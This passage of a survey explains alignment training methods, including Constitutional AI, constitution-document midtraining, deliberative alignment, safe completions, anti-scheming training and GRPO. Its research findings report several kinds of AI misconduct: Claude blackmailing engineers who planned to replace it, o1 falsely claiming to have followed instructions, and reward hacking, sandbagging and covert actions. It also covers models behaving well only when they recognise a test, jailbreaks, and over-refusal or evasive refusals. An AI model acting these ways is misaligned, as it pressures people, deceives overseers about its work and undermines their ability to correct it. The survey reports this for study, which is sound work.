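The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. A reward model based on human judgements rated each further revision less harmful but also less helpful. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models' revisions were almost as harmless without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

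### Second phase: a model makes the comparisons

The second phase is RLHF with a model instead of people judging harm, so Bai and colleagues called it reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model from the first phase writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, then receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked A and B. The principle might be to choose the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The label comes from the probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.35 and 0.15, the label is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7 in favour of A.

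InstructGPT's reward model learned from pairs with a definite winner. The same loss works with a fractional label $p$:

$$L=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_A)-r_\phi(x,y_B)$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a lead of about 0.85 for a label of 0.7. With a label of 1, the loss has no minimum, because a larger lead always lowers it. Fractional labels worked much better than definite ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

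Bai and colleagues also tried letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made its judgements more accurate on a test set of 438 comparisons, but after arguing for one answer, the model gave that answer nearly all the probability. They therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that no pair would train the preference model toward a score gap larger than 0.41. Without the limit, the final models gave more extreme answers.

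Anthropic then trained a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Starting from the first-phase model, it ran reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores as the reward.

### How it compared with human feedback

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better response at each turn. Their choices indicated that the supervised phase alone made a pretrained model more helpful and less harmful. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only RLHF model but more harmful than an RLHF model also trained on human judgements of harm. It was less helpful than both. After the second phase, the constitutional model was less harmful than all of these models, with little loss of helpfulness. It almost never gave evasive answers and usually explained its objections.

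The comparison probably favors the constitutional model. Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human-feedback model had learned from older comparisons in which crowdworkers often preferred evasive answers. The human-feedback models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the supervised phase that the constitutional model had. The result is good evidence that the whole process can work without human labels for harm. It doesn't show that AI comparisons are better than human ones, because the instructions and the starting point differed too.

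Over-optimisation appeared here as well. Models trained for too long became harsh with users or ended most answers to harmful prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Changing a sentence takes much less work than collecting new comparisons, which may be the method's most practical advantage.

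### From a list to a document

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes the 2022 constitution as a set of instructions to draw from at random, and the later one as an explanation of who Claude should be and why. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is meant to be the final authority on Claude's character, and all other guidance should agree with it. According to the announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes training data based on it and ranks possible responses by it, so the text still influences both phases.

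The most detailed public account of this training comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's order now has three stages:

1. The pretrained model reads synthetic documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well.
2. It learns by SFT from conversations in which the assistant handles difficult questions as the constitution asks.
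3. It goes through reinforcement learning in a varied set of environments.

The first stage, synthetic document training, is a small continuation of pretraining on text written by language models. The documents imitate formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts rather than exchanges between a user and an assistant, so this stage comes before the two phases of the RLHF pattern. It teaches the model about Claude before SFT teaches it how to answer as Claude.

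### Why Claude blackmailed engineers

Anthropic changed its training because of a failure it calls agentic misalignment. In a typical test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and discovers that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will use the affair as leverage. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

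Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the rewards in training had accidentally encouraged this behavior. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat, with no tools and no tasks to carry out. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

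### Demonstrations that give reasons

One remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands in which the assistant could reach its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to. They then measured Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
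|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Answers that decline the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written under instructions to weigh values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples in which the model always declined had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues got the 3% result by using the 2022 technique of adding an instruction when sampling the answers and removing it before training. The best version of the instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The answers then discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often just carried on with the legitimate task.

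Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a demonstration matter more than the action. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions also asked for openness and deference, and either could have helped without any ethical argument. The experiment does show that two sets of demonstrations with the same correct action can differ fivefold in effect. It also adds to the evidence that on-policy text isn't an advantage in itself, since answers sampled without the added instructions did worse than answers that the instructions had pushed away from the model's habits.

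The advice conversations are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude drafted and improved the scenarios, answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution to refer to. Skipping the rewrite raised misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%, while skipping the improvement of the scenarios raised it only to 2%.

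The 3 million tokens of advice improved test results as much as a set 28 times larger that closely imitated the test, and they generalised better. The advice model had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct, while the imitation scenarios brought little improvement. Training on such scenarios can therefore do harm, because it removes the symptom that the test was built to detect.

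Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that imitated the blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on the imitation scenarios, so the later models' scores are better evidence.

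### Teaching the constitution through documents

If a model relies on its general idea of how AIs behave in situations its training didn't cover, changing that idea should reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first tried 14 million tokens of stories in which a fictional AI acts in line with the constitution. The stories were not about blackmail, but they noticeably reduced misbehaviour after a generic round of SFT. A larger collection of constitutional documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

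The model recalled the constitution less well when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers. They think pretraining prepares models to learn facts from documents, while chat mostly teaches them how to use facts they already have. A chat example containing an unfamiliar claim may even teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

Across many experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, although memorizing a text is not the same as acting on it. The values the models attributed to Claude differed from the values they gave as their own, and this difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

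In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues had tested the same idea outside Anthropic by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When about 1% of the training text described AIs acting well in high-stakes situations, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 45% without the added text. The drop was nearly as large, from 40% to 6%, on questions from textbooks that none of the documents covered. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% with the added text and 34% without it. Choosing the better of two written options is a much easier test than resisting temptation during a task, but the result shows that SFT and DPO do not simply erase what a model learned from documents.

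### The same reinforcement learning from four starting points

Reinforcement learning might still make the preparation pointless, either by undoing it or by bringing an unprepared model to the same level. To find out, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the smallest Claude models:

| Snapshot | Constitutional documents | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses |
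| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

All four then went through reinforcement learning in the same environments, which were chosen to target harmlessness. During the runs, Kutasov and colleagues tested them for agentic misalignment and knowledge of the constitution, and ran the automated alignment assessment on them.

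Anthropic found that the snapshots that began more aligned kept their lead on all of these evaluations throughout the run. They misbehaved less and more often did something admirable. The unprepared snapshot also improved. Kutasov and colleagues go further, describing the interaction between preparation and reinforcement learning as positive and the final model as qualitatively better.

This gives the first phase a larger role than it had in 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted it mainly to move the model's answers in the right direction, so that reinforcement learning would have less to explore and could finish sooner. The four snapshots suggest that the starting point also affects the outcome of training, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models, so a longer second phase may not be able to replace the first.

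The KL penalty is one possible mechanism. If each snapshot is penalised for moving away from its own starting point, the best policy multiplies the odds between two behaviours by a factor that depends only on their rewards, so a snapshot that starts with better odds keeps its lead. Suppose two models would blackmail in 65% and 19% of cases, and the reward cuts the odds of blackmail tenfold in both. The rates fall to 15.7% and 2.3%. The gap in percentage points narrows, but the worse model goes from about three and a half times as likely to blackmail as the other to almost seven times as likely. A large enough reward would bring both rates so close to zero that the lead no longer mattered.

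Kutasov and colleagues chose the harmlessness environments because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, which gave the unprepared model its best chance of catching up. But this also meant that reinforcement learning never worked against the documents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a long run devoted to coding or mathematics, which makes up much of a modern second phase. It also did not include a snapshot trained with high-quality SFT but no documents, so it cannot show whether good demonstrations alone would have kept their lead.

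Most of Anthropic's harmlessness environments presented a harmful request in plain chat. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the user's request unchanged. Although the tools were useless for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Making training look more like agent work, even superficially, seems to help the model apply its safety training in agent work.

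### Evidence from other models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the counterpart documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without safety training.

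On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the expected order was still visible. In realistic chat, the copies with good and bad documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy with none. In agent tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average. The two companies' results can both be right, because OpenAI used invented scenarios where Anthropic used an explanation of its constitution, and OpenAI's subsequent reinforcement learning had nothing to do with safety. But OpenAI's second phase is closer to the case the four snapshots leave open, and in that phase the head start mostly disappeared.

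Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, brings Anthropic's first two stages to open models. A model reads documents that discuss a specification of its intended behaviour and then learns by SFT from answers that follow it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the released models again on agentic misalignment:

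| Rate of misaligned behaviour | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| SFT only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The main result also held up when Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 again, with misbehaviour rates of 44% after SFT alone and 6% after both stages. But the benefit of the documents depends heavily on the model. They removed nearly all the misbehaviour that SFT had left in Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3, where SFT had already worked well, they lowered the rate by only 3 percentage points in the repeated measurement.

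Another of the original experiments asked whether documents change what a model concludes from the same demonstrations. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to pro-American values, and the SFT examples then expressed the liking. If the documents really change how the model interprets the examples, the two together should strengthen the broader value $T$ by more than the sum of their separate effects:

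$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{SFT only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0$$

Baines and colleagues calculated this for two values in six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In several models, the documents had about the same effect with or without the matching examples.

### Conflicting examples and bad rewards

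Baines and colleagues found that later training can easily override what a model learned from documents. In one experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter and 8,192 demonstrations in which both methods gave the same answer, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where they differed. When 164 of those demonstrations favoured the lower price instead, the rate fell to 13%. The two models still explained and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

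The effect was less drastic in their version of Model Spec Midtraining. When 2% of the SFT answers contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for the model trained without the documents. When 20% did, the model trained on the documents returned to its original level.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when followed by SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when followed instead by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned before answering often cited the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. These are small artificial tasks, mostly with a single run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect the leading companies to have better methods. Still, real training data almost certainly contains some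 examples that conflict with a constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, in environments that reward it. This is the most important limit of their work, since training still needs sound rewards, and they consider keeping those rewards consistent with the constitution an unsolved part of the problem. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models and cannot fully explain why training on documents works better than training on chat.

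In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to protect a model against bad rewards before it encountered them. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned more generally. An instruction during reinforcement learning that presents the cheating as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny put the same message into 56,000 synthetic documents and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and held to that view in debates. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 coding problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating.

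The documents increased misalignment, which reached between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the runs without them. The instruction during training, by contrast, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct. Their documents defended a bad behaviour, whereas Anthropic's explain good ones, so the experiment doesn't test constitutional documents directly. But it shows that a model can express the intended belief and still generalise badly from a faulty reward. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in the coding problems, models given the same documents ended up less misaligned.

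## Deliberative alignment: a safety policy taught, then enforced by a judge model

Anthropic's 2022 method trained a model on answers that followed written principles, but left the principles out of the training examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method that trains a model on the rules as well. OpenAI used it to teach its o-series models, beginning with o1, to recall the relevant part of the company's safety policy and apply it before answering. These are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their final answer.

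In OpenAI's main example, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The hidden message asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, considers that the site itself may be legal, goes through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and concludes that it must refuse. It then does so in one sentence.

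According to OpenAI, the failures of earlier safety training occurred because models had to respond immediately, however complicated the case, and had to work out the rules from large numbers of labelled examples.

### First phase: demonstrations written with the policy in view

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes prompts sorted into safety categories, adds the policy text for the category to each one, and has the model write its reasoning and an answer.
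3. A judge model that also has the policy text scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts.
5. The model learns by SFT to produce the reasoning and the answer from the user's prompt alone.

No person writes any of the demonstrations. Step 4 makes this a form of context distillation, which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2021. They had been steering a model with a long prompt and wanted the same behaviour without it. So they trained the model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities it gave with the prompt:

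$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the added text, $x$ is the user's prompt and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The objective is a forward KL divergence, so SFT on samples from the prompted model also minimizes it. In 2022 Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the idea to step-by-step reasoning. Their model solved a problem with instructions and a scratchpad, then learned to give the final answer without either.

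OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt but keeps the reasoning. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model has to learn to reproduce the relevant rules from memory. It also has to learn which rules apply, since real users' requests don't come with a category label.

The judge's filter can make the demonstrations better than the prompted model's average. Suppose that model follows the policy in 80 of 100 samples, and the judge rejects 15 of the 20 failures and none of the successes. Of the 85 demonstrations left, 94% are correct. The text is still off-policy for the model without the policy in its prompt. (Some later methods have that model write the text and a copy with the policy score it.)

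### Second phase: the judge as reward model

In the second phase, the model answers new prompts without the policy, and the same judge scores the answers against it. Set beside InstructGPT, the method changes nearly every ingredient and keeps the order:

| | InstructGPT | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained GPT-3 | Reasoning model trained to be helpful |
| Source of demonstrations | Contractors | The model itself, with the policy in its prompt |
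| What SFT teaches | The answer | The reasoning and the answer |
| Second-phase scorer | Reward model trained on human rankings | Judge model that reads the policy |
| What the scorer receives | Prompt and answer | Prompt, answer and policy |

The last row omits the chain of thought because OpenAI shows it to the judge only when filtering demonstrations. *deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, says this is because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils' written reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils claimed to have studied original sources carefully, although they had used Wikipedia.

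Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't shield it from training. With $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The score $r$ depends only on the answer, but it also multiplies the term for the reasoning. Training therefore makes any reasoning that tends to lead to high-scoring answers more common, whether or not it is honest. The model no longer gets extra reward for reasoning that merely looks good.

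A possible drawback of this arrangement is that the judge can't see the model's reasoning, so it can't tell whether the model is truthful about it. Halstead and Westover tested this kind of truthfulness by asking OpenAI's models to execute a short program exactly as written, without skipping steps, and then report whether they had. The program searches for the factors of 6,340,427, which would take thousands of divisions. The models usually guessed that the number was prime (it is 1861 × 3407).

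They compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version that they say did not go through the second phase of deliberative alignment. They ran each model about 30 times on each of five versions of the prompt. In 61 runs, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the instructions, and in 60 it admitted that it hadn't. For o1, there were 123 false claims and 3 admissions. In the remaining runs, the model made no clear claim or the test hit a usage limit.

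The difference is large and in the direction Halstead and Westover had predicted. But o1 may also have had other training that o1-preview lacked, and they chose prompts that were good at producing false claims. OpenAI's published specification also let later instructions override its rule against lying, and they consider whether the model treated an absurd request as an invitation to pretend.

Other researchers do reward the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with several separate rewards, including one for the quality of the safety reasoning. Without that reward, the models became much less safe against both plain and disguised malicious requests. So scoring the reasoning can improve the answers, but this result does not address OpenAI's worry, because a model that had learned to write reassuring reasoning could do equally well on such tests.

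### How much each phase contributes

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two kinds of error. StrongREJECT measures whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. XSTest measures whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model can easily improve on one by doing worse on the other, but o1 achieved a better tradeoff between them than the other models. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a score of about 95% still left failures on ordinary chat refusals, the easy part of the problem.

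The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, since o1 was also more capable and could reason before answering. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the jailbreaks against models without this kind of reasoning, so attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

Ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, reveal more about the two phases. In the full paper's introduction, reproduced in *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI concludes that the supervised phase gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning.

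Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), models first learn from demonstrations to look up safety rules when needed, then go through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone left a safety gap of more than 10% at three model sizes. But that version also lacked the lookup, so the missing first phase may not explain the whole gap.

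*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes even more of a model's safety to the first phase. Pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were then trained only on Gemini's SFT data scored remarkably close to the finished products on several safety benchmarks. *Beyond SFT* (2025), by contrast, found that open reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were safer in nearly every category of risk than the same models fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of safety demonstrations. SFT also sometimes damaged the models' general reasoning.

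The quality of the demonstrations may be the main reason these results differ. Good demonstrations can bring a model close to its final level of safety, leaving reinforcement learning much less to add than it would have after weak ones. None of the three experiments tests this directly.

### The contrast with Constitutional AI

OpenAI presented deliberative alignment as the first method to teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before answering. This was a fair contrast with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, but the two are very similar, and Astral Codex Ten summed up deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus a chain of thought. In both, a model writes the demonstrations under written guidance that developers then remove, and a model judges the answers using written guidance.

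Most of the contrast no longer holds. Anthropic now trains Claude on many documents about its constitution before SFT, so the model does learn the text, and current Claude models can also reason before they answer.

The companies still differ in how they teach the rules. OpenAI trains the model on chains of thought that refer to the policy. Anthropic considers it an advantage that its documents don't directly inject reasoning into the model's scratchpad. Training directly on the reasoning makes the model more likely to consult the rules in cases that resemble the training prompts, but it may also make the chain of thought weaker evidence of what the model would have considered on its own.

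### GPT-5: a reward for safe help instead of refusal

The o-series models learned to decide whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3. The model supplied all the electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the request was in neutral technical language, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same details. The request is dual-use, meaning it could come from a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb.

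For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the supervised phase of deliberative alignment but gave the model three options while it wrote the demonstrations. It could answer in full, offer general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. The larger change came in the second phase, where two reward models now score each final answer from 0 to 1. One rates its safety under the policy, $s$, and the other its helpfulness, $h$. The reward is their product:

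$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0 and 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the dangerous instructions would get 0.5, almost as much as the refusal's 0.55. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so training rewards the model for doing more than refusing even when it can't assist with the request itself.

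Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusals and the other with safe completions, and keeping everything else the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and took four answers to each. The copy trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues judged that the extra failures were probably less serious.

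The helpfulness scores come with a complication. They cover only the answers that the grader considered safe, so the two averages may be based on different prompts. A separate test with people avoids much of this problem. Each pair of answers went to three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
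| Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are better evidence for the new reward, because GPT-5 Thinking differed from o3 in architecture, data and general ability, and OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour. The policy had been based on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now based on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier.

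Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This matters for dual-use requests, where some mistakes are probably inevitable.

### Training against covert actions

Mowshowitz argued that deliberative alignment would be frightening as a company's main alignment strategy. A content policy covers which requests a model should refuse, but it does little to address a model that is pursuing an aim of its own. Careful thought about the rules helps a model avoid mistakes if it shares its developers' aims, but the same training may only make a model with different aims better at doing the wrong thing. Because a model also judges the answers, an error in the initial setup could grow with each round.

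In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study applied both phases to o3 and o4-mini to reduce covert actions, which include lying, falsifying work, hiding broken rules and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the study's policy text had rules against deceptive and covert actions and guidance on what to do when those rules conflicted with other goals.

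The narrow training environments gave the model a reason to break a rule secretly and trained it to resist. Apollo Research then tested o3 on 26 evaluations that differed from the training in several ways and covered other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage and reward hacking. Its rate of covert action across these evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. The method therefore generalised well beyond its training examples, although it did not eliminate the behaviour.

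This result is hard to interpret, mainly because models often recognise tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discussed why this matters in a talk entitled *Can you just train models not to scheme?* A model may behave honestly because training has changed its behaviour in general, or because it has recognised the test and is trying to get the rater's approval. In the worst case, it behaves well for now so that it can pursue another goal later.

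Tests can understate how often a model acts covertly if the model recognises them. For example, if a model recognised 90% of its tests and never acted covertly in those, but did so in 4% of the others, the measured rate would be 0.4%, a tenth of the rate in situations that the model takes to be real. These figures are invented, but the study found that awareness of being tested probably accounts for part of the improvement. It also found that hidden goals could survive the training and that later training for capabilities eroded the gains, which is in line with OpenAI's 2026 experiment on alignment midtraining.

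Hobbhahn described the study as the easy, non-adversarial case, unlike Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents". The study is still a more demanding test of deliberative alignment than chat refusals, and the large drop is encouraging.

### What survives from the base model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, asked whether the method replaces a model's old behaviour or adds new behaviour alongside it. Their teachers were reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters, which wrote demonstrations with safety policies in the prompt. They trained smaller models on these demonstrations, using students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training. They then trained some of the students further with reinforcement learning.

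Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but some did little to make particular students safer. Weak teachers also reduced students' general performance. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each trained student with the same model before safety training, here called the base model. For an answer of $L$ tokens, they calculated

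$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big)$$

where $t_{<l}$ is the text before token $l$. The divergence was usually lower for unsafe answers, which means that the trained model was behaving more like its old self when it wrote them. A comparison of the two models' internal activations at the last token separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly.

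Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a safeguard that samples eight answers and keeps the one whose activations are least similar to the base model's. On three sets of jailbreaks, the share of successful attacks fell by 28%, 31% and 35% on average. After reinforcement learning, the same selection still lowered it by 22%, 35% and 48%, so the second phase had not removed the old behaviour either. The safeguard reduced performance by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. Choosing the answers in which the model was most confident raised the success of attacks on all three sets.

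This is good evidence that the model can often produce a safer answer, but weaker evidence that its unsafe answers come from the base model. A refusal that first works through a safety policy will look unlike anything an ordinary chat model writes, so safe answers would score as more distant regardless of what caused the unsafe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained the students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. This may preserve more of the old behaviour than full fine-tuning does.

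OpenAI's own models might be less affected, because the o-series demonstrations came from the same kind of model that learned from them, which avoids the mismatch between teacher and student. But OpenAI's method starts with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. If some of that model's behaviour remains after both phases, a successful jailbreak could bring back a tendency to comply with almost any request.

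## DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with and without demonstrations

InstructGPT, Anthropic's constitutional models and OpenAI's o-series all learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while R1 first learned from a few thousand demonstrations and then went through three more stages. Comparing the two helps show what the demonstration phase contributes, but the comparison is imperfect because many of R1's demonstrations were edited versions of R1-Zero's answers.

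DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations because solutions written by people often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them, and it suspected that a model trained to imitate such solutions would explore less (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

### Rewards that a program can check

An ordinary program scores R1-Zero's outputs. On a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a box and the program compares it with the known answer, giving 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. On a programming problem, the program runs the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that keep the reasoning inside designated tags, but neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

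DeepSeek chose these verifiable rewards because it had seen models exploit learned reward models in large runs, the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Verifiable rewards suit a narrower range of tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for instance, because their correctness was difficult to determine. A faulty argument that happens to reach the right number also receives the full reward.

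### GRPO: grading answers against each other

PPO, the update rule behind InstructGPT, needs a value model to forecast how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the forecast. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and measures each one's reward $r_i$ against the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Other groups of four give different weights:

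| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

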